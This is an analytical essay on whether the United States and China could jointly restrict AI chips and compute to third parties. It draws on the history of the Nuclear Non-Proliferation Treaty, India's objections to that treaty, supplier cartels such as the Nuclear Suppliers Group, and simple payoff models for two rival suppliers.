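Beijing's reaction to the November rule gives some support to Mallaby's claim that China will not help police other countries while American controls are aimed at it. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry was discussing joint controls on third parties, so their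 objections do not prove that China would refuse such controls.

McGuire replies that no government wants an AI model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to produce. China has that interest whatever chips it can buy, he argues, so Washington should not have to make concessions to get its help. He also doubts that Beijing would keep its side of a deal if American chips helped it pull ahead. Reuters reported that Trump and Xi reached an agreement on human involvement in military decisions within days of the new rule, so the two governments can still reach agreements during a dispute over chips. But this one concerned their own armed forces and did not require China to refuse anyone a sale.

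McGuire's reply works better for terrorism than for chip smuggling. To help stop chips from reaching North Korea or Iran, Beijing would have to share shipping records and reveal who really owns the trading companies involved. American officials could use the same information to catch chips on their way to China. Beijing would be strengthening a system aimed mainly at itself, so it could reasonably refuse even if it wanted North Korea to have no chips.

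McGuire's side can answer that Washington does not now need China's help to deny chips to third parties, because Chinese factories make too few to supply anyone else. That would change if China began to produce more chips than its own companies could use.

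## The case against any two-power arrangement

Some critics would reject joint denial even if Washington and Beijing could agree on it. Their oldest objection is that it would be unfair, and India made most of that argument against the NPT in the 1960s.

### What India and others objected to

In November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted five principles for a non-proliferation treaty, drawn from a memorandum by the non-aligned members of the Geneva committee. Two of them called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear countries and for the treaty to be a step towards disarmament. *NPT@50*, a study of Indian government papers by IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, reports that India later said the American and Soviet text did not meet these principles.

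In *NPT and Security Assurances*, an internal note of April 1968, the Indian ambassador M. A. Husain listed his government's public objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: it let the nuclear powers go on building weapons, had no firm link to disarmament, hampered other countries' civilian nuclear work and imposed inspections only on those countries. The United States and Britain had offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors, except where national security was involved. Husain thought this offer was worth little, because a government could hide anything behind a weapons program. The Soviet Union refused to make a similar offer.

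India objected especially to Article V, under which other countries could get peaceful nuclear explosions only as a service from the nuclear powers. Husain called this "atomic apartheid". Sweden complained more mildly that the draft let the powers provide the service country by country, so they could favour their friends. It wanted an international body to control the service instead.

American allies had complaints too. The National Security Archive documents show that Italian officials were unhappy about "second-class status" and that an Australian prime minister did not want to give up the bomb for 25 years without knowing how his region would change. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty.

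Several governments wanted the Nonproliferation Treaty to include a penalty if the nuclear powers did not disarm. Burma proposed letting members withdraw in that case, and Romania proposed that members consider what to do if five years passed without a specific disarmament measure. Spain wanted the treaty to run for only 20 years. The final text provided for a review conference after five years and a decision on renewal after 25, but the other members' duty to forgo nuclear weapons would not lapse if the nuclear powers kept their own.

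Indian officials were less principled in private. Husain told his government that its complaint about the powers' growing arsenals was "purely tactical", since most countries thought that belonged in a different treaty. Washington and Moscow had also told India privately that they had to keep their lead over China. P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, drafted *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968), under which the delegation was to vote for stronger disarmament clauses and then explain that they did not go far enough. He added that it was "safe to predict that they will not" go far enough.

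IDSA concludes that India used idealism to cover its national interest, including its wish to keep the option of a bomb. That is probably right, since the government was planning to reject even an improved treaty. But the obligations were unequal whatever India's motives, and Italy made the same complaint before joining. The Indian papers suggest that some governments will use fairness as a reason to stay out of an AI agreement and that no concession will satisfy them.

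### How the treaty's promises have fared

Non-nuclear countries had their best chance to press for disarmament in 1995, when the treaty came up for renewal. They could have extended it for a limited period or threatened to let it expire. Instead the conference extended it forever, without a vote. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), an essay critical of the organisations that promote the treaty, argues that this helped make the nuclear powers' superiority permanent.

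The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total was far below the Cold War peak, but the United States and Russia still owned about 90 per cent of it. New START, which limited those two arsenals, expired in February 2026.

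The NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence about Iran rather than disarmament. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on the sentence and Iran would not accept it. The 2022 conference failed after Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

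Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference partly on the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious discussion of disarmament. The changes between drafts of the conference's outcome document are consistent with that. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last version dropped a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the powers to keep their weapons indefinitely, as well as criticism of their new weapons programs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the powers were wrong to expect other countries to keep their promises while they neglected their own.

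The record on peaceful technology is harder to judge. Husain reported in 1968 that most governments were satisfied with the treaty's civilian articles. Later complaints concern conditions that suppliers added. An IDSA commentary, for example, argues that requiring wider safeguards before any nuclear trade goes against the spirit of Article IV. India has a weak claim under that article because it never joined the treaty.

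### The same complaints about compute

An AI agreement without a mutual cap would repeat the inequality that India objected to. The United States and China would keep building stronger systems while deciding how much compute everyone else could have. The NPT used a cut-off date to define its privileged group, and an AI agreement would in effect define one by which countries were ahead when the two governments signed it.

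Today a country that the United States refuses to supply can hope that China will eventually sell it chips, and can already download Chinese models. Joint denial is meant to remove that alternative. Brazil and India both abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the NPT in 1968. American chip controls have since covered both, India under the diffusion rule and Brazil under the November 2026 rule, and neither has much reason to welcome a second power restricting its access to compute.

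Mallaby's offer of AI services awkwardly resembles the 1968 promise of peaceful nuclear explosions, because the supplier would again provide the benefit and keep the technology. Countries that relied on the 1968 promise lost almost nothing, because little came of peaceful explosions, but hospitals, banks and ministries that depend on a foreign AI service could lose a great deal if the supplier cut them off.

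Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, doubts that either government would put safety before its own advantage. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) wants a coalition of "middle powers", mainly European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, to write common rules and share ways of testing models. One of his models is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund and run together. Britain, Canada and Japan have already signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject.

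Capri admits that most of these countries run their critical infrastructure on American technology. They could test models and agree on rules, but they could not force Washington or Beijing to follow those rules. He still wants them to keep trying to involve both governments. His plan would give other countries a say, but it would do little to keep chips from North Korea.

Another objection is secrecy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* mainly attacks American efforts to hold back China, but it also warns that the most advanced AI development is increasingly done in secret. This would make it harder for other governments, including American allies, to tell how close the leading companies were to AI that matches people across most tasks. Under joint denial, those governments would have to trust both powers' account of the danger used to justify denying them compute.

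### China's public position

Beijing made the fairness argument itself when it denounced the NPT in 1968. Since joining the treaty, it has presented itself at the UN as the defender of developing countries' access to technology. In November 2021 it put a resolution on the subject to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It was China's first arms-control resolution there in nearly 30 years, according to China Times' *耿爽：國際安全領域不濫用出口管制 聯大一委通過中方決議*. Geng Shuang, who led the Chinese delegation, said governments had set up export-control arrangements with good intentions but often abused them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 26 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.

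The UN General Assembly resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) says that controls against the spread of weapons should be "transparent and open to participation by all States" and should not deny developing countries technology they need for peaceful purposes. It also says that universal, non-discriminatory agreements are the best way to deal with proliferation. The Assembly adopted it that December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so China won the vote without a majority of the UN's members. When China brought a follow-up in 2022, its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, told the First Committee that supporting it was not "an act of taking sides", according to teleSUR's *UNGA First Committee Adopts Chinese-Tabled Draft Resolution* (2022).

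China has since taken the same approach to AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. A year later, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which 29 countries joined in Shanghai in July 2026. Capri sees commercial motives behind the plan and argues that Beijing uses the UN to spread Chinese technical standards and open-source systems and to bring in customers for Chinese companies.

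If China signed a public agreement with the United States to ration compute, it would contradict nearly all of this. The two countries would have negotiated the controls in private, no other country could join as an equal, and many of the buyers they refused would be developing countries. The agreement might do Beijing more political harm than nonproliferation did Moscow in the 1960s. Moscow at least kept the bomb from West Germany, whereas Beijing has no comparable enemy that it could keep from getting AI.

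But the 2021 resolution leaves China more room to restrict exports than Chinese speeches suggest. It asks governments to lift restrictions "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations", so China could still refuse to export goods that Security Council sanctions forbid. It also does not condemn exclusive supplier groups outright. China has belonged to one of them, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 2004. The group's members coordinate their nuclear exports and decide who else may join.

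Beijing does not always side with less powerful countries either. In October 2026 a UN committee called on the nuclear powers to meet their disarmament obligations. According to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), 150 countries voted in favour and seven, including China, voted against. China may have disliked other parts of the Japanese text, but it accepted being in a very small minority.

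China could therefore help deny compute to terrorists, or to a country under UN sanctions, without abandoning its public position. It could also restrict its own exports under Chinese law without calling this cooperation with the United States. China would find it much harder to defend a published list of countries that it and the United States had chosen alone.

### Whether AI belongs in a nonproliferation system at all

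Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the nuclear comparison is a mistake no matter who runs the controls. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they point out that nuclear technology's most important political use is in weapons, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is a commercial technology with uses in almost every industry. It might help someone make a biological weapon, but so might an advanced scientific education, which governments do not ration.

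Most countries that joined the NPT gave up a weapon they had no prospect of building. A country that accepted strict limits on AI compute could miss out on better medicine, research and public services, so the objection that the arrangement is unfair is stronger than it was for the NPT in 1968.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons and AI confer power differently. Even one old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, so a treaty has a clear line to enforce. AI becomes more useful gradually, so governments would have to choose a threshold and keep moving it, and a country just below the line might be almost as capable as one just above it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could create a sharp divide if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage, but they regard that idea as unproven, whereas the whole draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on it.

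Denial can be useful even without a sharp line. If each improvement in AI makes an attacker somewhat more dangerous, keeping a hostile state two years behind has some value. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls cause delay but doubt that they can do more, because a country that cannot buy a product has an incentive to develop a substitute. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere, and they think AI has no such input.

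Critics of denial would rather rely on standards, and cite bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Airlines follow common rules because they want to land in each other's countries, and AI companies might accept common tests for a similar reason. Such tests would not restrain a terrorist group or a government that had no wish to sell its models abroad. The FDA is also an odd example for these critics because it can keep a product off the market, which is why Mallaby cites it too.

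RAND compared AI with several technologies, including encryption, genetic engineering, and nuclear power and weapons. It treated controlling physical goods and controlling information as separate problems. On that view, nuclear rules might offer lessons for chips even if they are a poor guide to model weights.

### Why countries accepted an unequal treaty

Supporters of joint denial can answer that the NPT was unfair and countries joined anyway. Only four countries voted against it in the General Assembly in 1968, and 21 abstained. It now has 191 parties. Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which had refused to sign, all joined in the 1990s, and North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal.

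Membership suggests that governments gained something from the treaty's terms, though it does not prove that they thought those terms fair. One explanation, found in the American documents, is that the treaty could keep a neighbour from getting a bomb. Pakistan would not sign because India would not, and Argentina and Chile held back because of Brazil. For these countries, the superpowers' promises were secondary to that benefit. Compute limits probably would not offer the same benefit, because Argentina has much less reason to fear a large Brazilian data centre than it had to fear a Brazilian bomb.

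The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had worked on nonproliferation in the Carter administration, defended nuclear inequality on moral grounds in 1986. According to *The Nonproliferation Complex*, he argued that it could be acceptable if the nuclear powers kept their weapons only for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, preserved other countries' independence and relied less on the weapons over time. By that standard, two governments racing to build stronger AI while refusing it to others would have a poor case. They could improve it by accepting limits themselves, or by agreeing that other countries' restraint would lapse on a fixed date if the two had not accepted limits by then. Burma and Romania wanted a similar condition in 1968.

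An offer of AI services would also be more attractive if neither government could withdraw it alone. Sweden's proposal for peaceful nuclear explosions is a possible model. An international body whose members included customers could guarantee access and decide when to end it. Washington and Beijing would lose some freedom to punish unfriendly governments, which may be why neither has offered such an arrangement.

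The best reply to the fairness objection is to deny compute to very few parties. If the two powers denied it only to terrorist groups and countries already under UN arms sanctions, almost every government could buy freely, and China could cite Security Council decisions. Even the Cairo Review article accepts that early supporters of compute controls may have been right to worry about terrorists. But a short list would still impose checks on many innocent buyers. To keep chips from North Korea, officials have to examine shipments through third countries, as the November rule already requires for Malaysia and Singapore.

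## Why rival powers restrain third parties, and whether it worked

A short list of forbidden buyers would also be easier to enforce. The burden of enforcement is central to the explanation of the NPT in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015). The paper argues that the treaty combined a cartel forced on other countries by the superpowers with a bargain that gave those countries enough in return, and that neither would have worked alone. Most scholars had described it as only one or the other. A few countries wanted the bomb whatever the terms, and the superpowers had to coerce them. They could manage this only because most countries complied willingly.

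Willing compliance depended on coercion, because countries that could do without the bomb needed to believe that somebody would stop a neighbour from building one. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build the bomb quickly. He said it had no wish to, but that this would depend on whether West Germany got one (Verdier 2008, *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*). If the superpowers had let one determined country through, others like Sweden might have reconsidered, and Washington and Moscow would have had more countries to coerce than they could manage. Kaplow (2014) describes a similar process in international agreements generally, in which a long record with few violations makes members more likely to comply and widespread cheating encourages more of it.

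### Why Washington needed Moscow

In a roundtable on *Stopping the Bomb*, a 2018 book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, Coe argues that if Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would have armed its own friends in response (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019). Neither superpower would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence over those friends. President Kennedy, for example, worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons.

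Miller puts more weight on the fear of a chain reaction. In his account, China's 1964 test persuaded American officials that each new nuclear power would lead to others, so making exceptions for friends would soon let the weapons spread out of control. Coe answers that the chain reaction cannot have been very strong, because the United States stopped most other countries from getting the bomb even after six had followed it. He also dates the change of policy earlier, because from 1961, after France's first test but before China's, Kennedy was discouraging allies from building their own weapons.

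Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' cooperation to trouble with newly nuclear-armed allies, France in NATO and China in its alliance with Moscow. They write that until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in arming selected clients. They call the cooperation "collusion" because the two governments reached their understanding privately and sometimes disguised it. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted to countries that stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or broke it, and found support for their predictions. The data are good evidence that Washington and Moscow both opposed proliferation but weaker evidence of why, because a superpower that opposed a new nuclear country purely for its own reasons would often have reacted the same way.

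In the review forum that Maddux introduced, the historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disputes the cause. He argues that the United States could share nuclear weapons with its allies fairly safely only while the Soviet Union could not strike America. Once it could, Washington needed tight control of every weapon on its side, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba showed the danger. Nuti quotes a Soviet diplomat to show that Germany was Moscow's main concern. The diplomat said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

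The German explanation fits the concessions the two sides traded in 1966. The parity explanation fits if parity means only that each side could devastate the other. It fits less well if parity means equal arsenals, because Moscow was still building missiles by the hundred after it signed the treaty. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing would have reason to cooperate on denying AI compute to third parties once their own clients became harder to control. If Nuti is right, they would first need to feel vulnerable to each other and want to settle a larger dispute.

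### Competition before cooperation

The superpowers spent much of the 1950s competing to give nuclear technology away. In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Colgan and Miller (2019) argue that Soviet efforts to shame the United States prompted Atoms for Peace, which Washington hoped would keep its clients loyal and attract new ones. Moscow tried to outbid Washington with its own program. The two then worked together on the IAEA because sharing had begun to threaten their dominance over the countries they were helping. Colgan and Miller present this single case study as a test of whether their argument is plausible, so it cannot show that outbidding usually ends in cooperation.

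American and Chinese AI policy now looks more like US and Soviet nuclear policy in the 1950s, when the two powers competed to supply other countries, than in 1968, when they worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington offers chips to partners such as the United Arab Emirates, and Beijing offers other countries access to its models. The NPT was signed fifteen years after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, and by then other countries had already received a good deal of nuclear technology.

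This kind of rivalry benefits buyers. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, describes a market of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", her word for great powers that limit what suppliers can sell. Suppliers compete for market share by offering better prices, better equipment and looser conditions. She calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose among 210 groups of four to play off against one another. She thinks this market played a key role in India's nuclear program.

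Gheorghe expects control of the nuclear market to be strongest under one great power, weaker under two, and weakest under several. She expects two powers to control it less well the more intensely they compete. She counts seven new nuclear states between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. South Africa also gave up its weapons during the last period.

The rate at which new countries acquired nuclear weapons fell during the Cold War partly because the first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union. Without them, the rate drops only from one new nuclear country every six years to one every eight. Gheorghe also thinks the superpowers were largely incapable of cooperating against proliferation in the period that includes the whole NPT negotiation. The decline after 1990 supports her theory better, though ten cases are very few for testing any theory.

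Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland likewise find in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of the Cold War strengthened nonproliferation. Countries that refused to join the treaty had more chances to evade pressure while there were two superpowers. This supports McGuire's preference for a large American lead rather than joint management with China. But Washington and Moscow continued to cooperate after 1991. Gibbons (2021) dates the breakdown to Russia's incursion into Ukraine in 2014.

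Gibbons also describes an earlier dispute, at a technical meeting in 2012, when Russia challenged an IAEA plan to make inspections more efficient. Russia had previously supported the plan, which would not have applied to Russia, and she suspects that anti-American feeling caused the change. If so, a wider quarrel can damage cooperation that places almost no burden on a government. Beijing's anger over the chip controls could likewise damage cooperation, even on measures it would otherwise favour.

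### Threats and rewards

Two powers that agree to restrain other countries still have to get those countries to comply. Verdier treats the NPT as a contract that a nuclear cartel offers to other countries. Countries that accept get a reward, those that refuse suffer a penalty, and those that accept and then cheat face a separate penalty if inspectors catch them.

A single treaty spares the cartel from negotiating with each country, but it gives some countries more than they would have needed to join. In Verdier's solution, the cartel sets the treaty's terms to suit countries with little use for a bomb, such as Mexico, Senegal and Morocco. It also makes individual promises or threats to countries with more dangerous neighbours, such as offering military protection or threatening to withdraw it. A few countries would demand so much that the cartel does better to leave them out and punish them.

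Suppose arming brings a country a net benefit of 6. If the penalty for refusing the treaty is 2, a reward of 4 is just enough to make it sign. But if inspectors catch only half the cheats, deterring cheating takes a penalty of at least 8, on top of losing the reward. Raising the penalty for refusal to 4 lets the rival powers cut the reward to 2, but the penalty for cheating must then rise to 10. A government that signs mainly to escape punishment has more reason to cheat, so a policy that relies on threats needs good inspection or heavy penalties for cheating. The same would apply to a country that promised not to pass on AI chips only because Washington and Beijing had threatened to cut it off.

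Verdier assumes the cartel acts as a single player. That was a reasonable simplification for the superpowers once they had agreed on the treaty, but whether Washington and Beijing could act together is the question in dispute.

### Whether the treaty and sanctions worked

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the early Cold War. This does not prove that the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped the others, because the countries most willing to join were those that did not want nuclear weapons. Members would have built fewer weapons than non-members even if the treaty had changed nothing.

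This bias could be large. In a hypothetical world of 100 countries, 20 want the bomb. Half of those 20 join the treaty, as do all 80 of the others. If the treaty has no effect and half of the countries that want the bomb build it, five of the 90 members get nuclear weapons, or about 6 per cent. Five of the ten non-members also get them, or 50 per cent, so a simple comparison of the two rates would make the treaty look very effective even though it did nothing.

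The bias is in the opposite direction for sanctions. A government that expects severe sanctions may never start a nuclear program, so the governments that Washington sanctions are mostly those willing to endure them. Sanctions then appear to fail even if the threat has deterred many other governments.

Miller tries to allow for this in *Stopping the Bomb*. He argues that American sanctions work when the threat is credible and the target country depends heavily on American trade, aid or troops. Congress can make the threat credible by writing it into law, and the government can do so by punishing a country. He tests this with statistics and with histories of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran. Coe and Julia Macdonald, two of the reviewers in Saunders and colleagues, found his case for the effect of sanctions convincing. But Macdonald pointed out that nuclear exporters began to tighten their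 own rules in the mid-1970s, just as American sanctions became stricter, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. This conclusion follows from their theory, so it is only as strong as the theory. Bell (2023) similarly credits American policy as a whole with influencing the historical pattern of proliferation. Bell lists cooperation with Moscow among the policies that worked, along with pressure on allies, sanctions and leverage over civilian nuclear programs. The evidence is therefore better for American pressure than for the treaty alone or for joint action with Moscow.

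The treaty may also have helped make that pressure effective. Kaplow (2015) finds that the nonproliferation agreements a country has joined affect how likely other governments are to take costly action if it seeks the bomb. It is less clear whether other countries restrain themselves because the great powers do. Scheinman (2021) calls the record largely inconclusive on whether disarmament slows proliferation, so a mutual cap on AI might not make third countries much more willing to accept limits.

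Miller's finding about dependence suggests that Washington would most need Beijing's help with countries that depend on China, such as North Korea. Countries that rely on American chips have a lot to lose from American sanctions, but North Korea has almost no trade with the United States to lose.

### An illustration with two suppliers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two suppliers can each sell a dangerous technology to the same buyer. A supplier gains s if it alone makes the sale, or s/2 if both sell. Once the buyer is armed, each supplier suffers harm h, whoever made the sale. If h is 4, the payoffs are as follows.

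| Gain from a sole sale (s) | Both refuse | Only one sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 each | Seller −1, other −4 | −2.5 each |
| 6 | 0 each | Seller 2, other −4 | −1 each |
| 10 | 0 each | Seller 6, other −4 | 1 each |

When s is 3, neither supplier wants to sell if the other refuses. But a supplier that expects the other to sell will sell too, because the harm will occur either way and getting half the business cuts its loss from 4 to 2.5. Each therefore needs only assurance that the other is not selling, which shared shipping records might provide.

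When s is 6, each supplier does better by selling, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance no longer helps, because a supplier certain that the other will refuse can still gain 2 by selling. Repetition might help. Suppose a new buyer appears every year and a single sale ends the agreement for good. A supplier that cheats gains 2 at once and loses 1 in every later year, so a supplier will keep the agreement only if it values next year's payoff at least two-thirds as much as this year's. The other supplier must also be able to detect the sale.

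When s is 10, both suppliers gain even if they both sell, so they have no shared interest in refusing. If there were three suppliers and all of them sold, each would get a third of 10, which is less than the harm of 4, so all three would do better by refusing together. But any one of them could still gain 6 by selling alone, and each government would have one more competitor to watch.

The historical explanations can be read as claims about s and h. The superpowers learned from France and China that arming an ally brought less influence than they had hoped, which lowered s. Mutual vulnerability raised h. Competition for clients or market share raises s, which is why restraint was unlikely while the superpowers were outbidding each other in the 1950s.

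### What a Chinese chip surplus would change

For advanced AI chips, Beijing's s is probably close to zero today, because Chinese AI companies are short of chips themselves.

A chip surplus would change that. Exports would earn money and influence, and larger production runs would make each chip cheaper. Foreign customers would also build their systems around Chinese hardware, which would make later sales easier. If these gains pushed s above h, Washington could no longer rely on Beijing's own caution. American denial would increase the temptation to sell, because Beijing would get the whole sale instead of half of it. Epoch AI's low estimates for Huawei suggest that a surplus is still some way off. Beijing would give up little by promising restraint before then, but the promise would do little for Washington until China had chips to spare, which is also when Beijing would be most tempted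 to break it.

Beijing might also suffer less than Washington if a particular buyer got the technology. Suppose s is 6 for both, but h is 4 for the United States and only 2 for China, perhaps because the buyer is friendly to Beijing. If both sell, China gains 1 and the United States loses 1. China would want a payment of at least 1 to refuse, and Washington would pay at most 1 for mutual refusal, so no bargain would leave both better off. Mallaby's kind of trade would work better when the buyer worries both governments.

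Open-weight models are a harder problem than chips. Each additional download costs the developer almost nothing, takes no computing power away from Chinese companies, and adds to China's influence. The prisoner's dilemma could therefore arise for models long before it does for chips.

The example overstates the danger by treating a buyer as either armed or unarmed. Chips add capability gradually, so a supplier that refuses to sell can still limit the harm when another sells, at least until the buyer can get all the chips it wants elsewhere.

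### Which conditions hold today

Coe and Vaynman left open whether China would share the Soviet Union's wish to collude with the United States, and Macdonald raised that question in the 2017 forum. The answer depends on several conditions that Coe and Vaynman's theory and the others require.

| Condition | How it stands between Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|
| Both fear the same third parties | Probably true of terrorists, but doubtful for states friendly to one side |
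| Most countries would comply willingly | Plausible for a short list of forbidden buyers, but unlikely for a general limit on compute |
| Clients become harder to control once they have the technology | Neither power has yet had an obvious AI counterpart to France or China in the 1960s |
| The two powers control the supply | Largely true of advanced chips, mostly through the United States and its allies, but not of models already published |
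| Each is vulnerable to the other | True of nuclear weapons, but uncertain for AI, where the United States has far more compute |
| Their rivalry leaves room for cooperation | Possible on narrow subjects, judging by their talks in 2026 |

The Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, warned in January 2026 that the new nuclear arms race was pushing other countries towards nuclear weapons while weakening the means of restraining them. Its call for the great powers to renew their cooperation on nuclear security suggests that even the original nonproliferation model is no longer working well.

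The German question has no good AI counterpart. Scheinman notes that Soviet leaders also saw the benefit of keeping the bomb from Japan. Beijing might well want to keep frontier AI from Japan, but Washington would be unlikely to agree because its chip controls depend on Japanese toolmakers. Terrorist groups are a more promising common concern because neither government has a reason to protect them. But an agreement to keep AI from them would have to cover open models, which Beijing benefits from sharing.

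## Moscow as a fellow supplier in the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Two rivals that both want to keep a technology from terrorists or hostile states can still disagree about which goods to withhold, from whom and on what terms. Starting in the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union worked out common rules for nuclear exports with other suppliers, most of them American allies. Washington met more resistance from these allies than from Moscow on the most important rules.

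### A list and matching letters

Article III.2 of the NPT requires safeguards on exports of nuclear material and of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, but the treaty doesn't list that equipment. Exporters therefore met under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a list. They finished two memoranda in August 1974, one on materials such as uranium and plutonium and the other on equipment. The Zangger Committee says the result is called the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards.

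The committee had no power to bind anyone. Its members exchanged notes in which each declared that it would apply the list through its own export law. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) records that on 22 August 1974 eight governments, including the American, Soviet and British ones, also wrote to the agency about their commitments. The agency published the letters and the list on 3 September. The eight now had the same export policy without negotiating or ratifying a new treaty. Members also give each other confidential yearly reports on their exports to non-nuclear countries outside the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

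The Zangger Committee's list covered equipment but not the knowledge needed to build it, and it did not apply to France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT. American officials feared that other suppliers would ignore the list if France sold the same goods without safeguards.

### India's test and the London meetings

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Secretary of State Kissinger admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, since India had also used American heavy water, which lets some reactors run on natural uranium. He told his staff that any new nuclear country would threaten fifty others before it threatened the United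 States, so other governments should share the work of prevention. He decided to approach Moscow and Paris first.

The Ford Library's *Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, an American briefing paper, reports that Soviet officials were willing to go beyond the trigger list and discuss uranium enrichment technology, the reprocessing technology used to extract plutonium from used fuel, and special limits on sales to regions such as the Middle East. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko seemed to have a two-power arrangement in mind. The American ambassador, Walter Stoessel, replied that other suppliers could get around it. Igor Morokhov, a senior Soviet atomic energy official, then said he personally favoured a conference of exporters.

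The State Department judged in 1974 that Soviet export policy was at least as restrictive as American policy in every area, according to *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (Orlov and Semenov, 2021). But the department also noted that the Soviet Union exported little nuclear technology at the time, which meant that strict rules would cost Moscow few sales.

France had more to lose and set conditions for attending. Kissinger promised that the suppliers would decide by consensus, keep their meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. He agreed because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France, but the consensus rule let the most reluctant member limit what the whole group could adopt.

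The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany and Japan met in London in April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, addressed to Kissinger, reports that they soon agreed on most of the basic conditions for nuclear exports. A buyer would have to promise not to use its imports to make an explosive, accept safeguards on them, protect them from theft and pass them on only under the same conditions.

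The guidelines that the seven completed that November added "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Buyers of an enrichment plant would need the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. The accompanying trigger list now included know-how as well as equipment. The United States proposed requiring suppliers to take part in running such plants, but after strong opposition their participation became optional.

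The group, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), grew to fifteen members, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. It met in secret until press leaks added to suspicions that it was a cartel. Partly to answer those suspicions, the members had the IAEA publish the guidelines in February 1978. Each government applied the guidelines as its own national policy, as with the Zangger list.

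### Which side Moscow took

The 1975 guidelines did not settle the dispute over full-scope safeguards. If a country imported one reactor and built a second by itself, inspectors could visit only the imported one under the guidelines, and the country could use the other to make plutonium for a bomb. Full-scope safeguards would cover both. Canada wanted suppliers to refuse any country that did not accept them. France called this "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and West Germany generally sided with France.

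*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) uses British government files to trace the argument over full-scope safeguards. By mid-1975 British officials thought that four of the seven suppliers supported them and that two more would go along if France did. Britain also considered a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled inspected material would come under inspection. Officials hoped that France would dislike this rule almost as much as full-scope safeguards, and would settle for requiring full-scope safeguards only on sales of the most sensitive equipment. France did not, and the guidelines went ahead without a full-scope safeguards condition.

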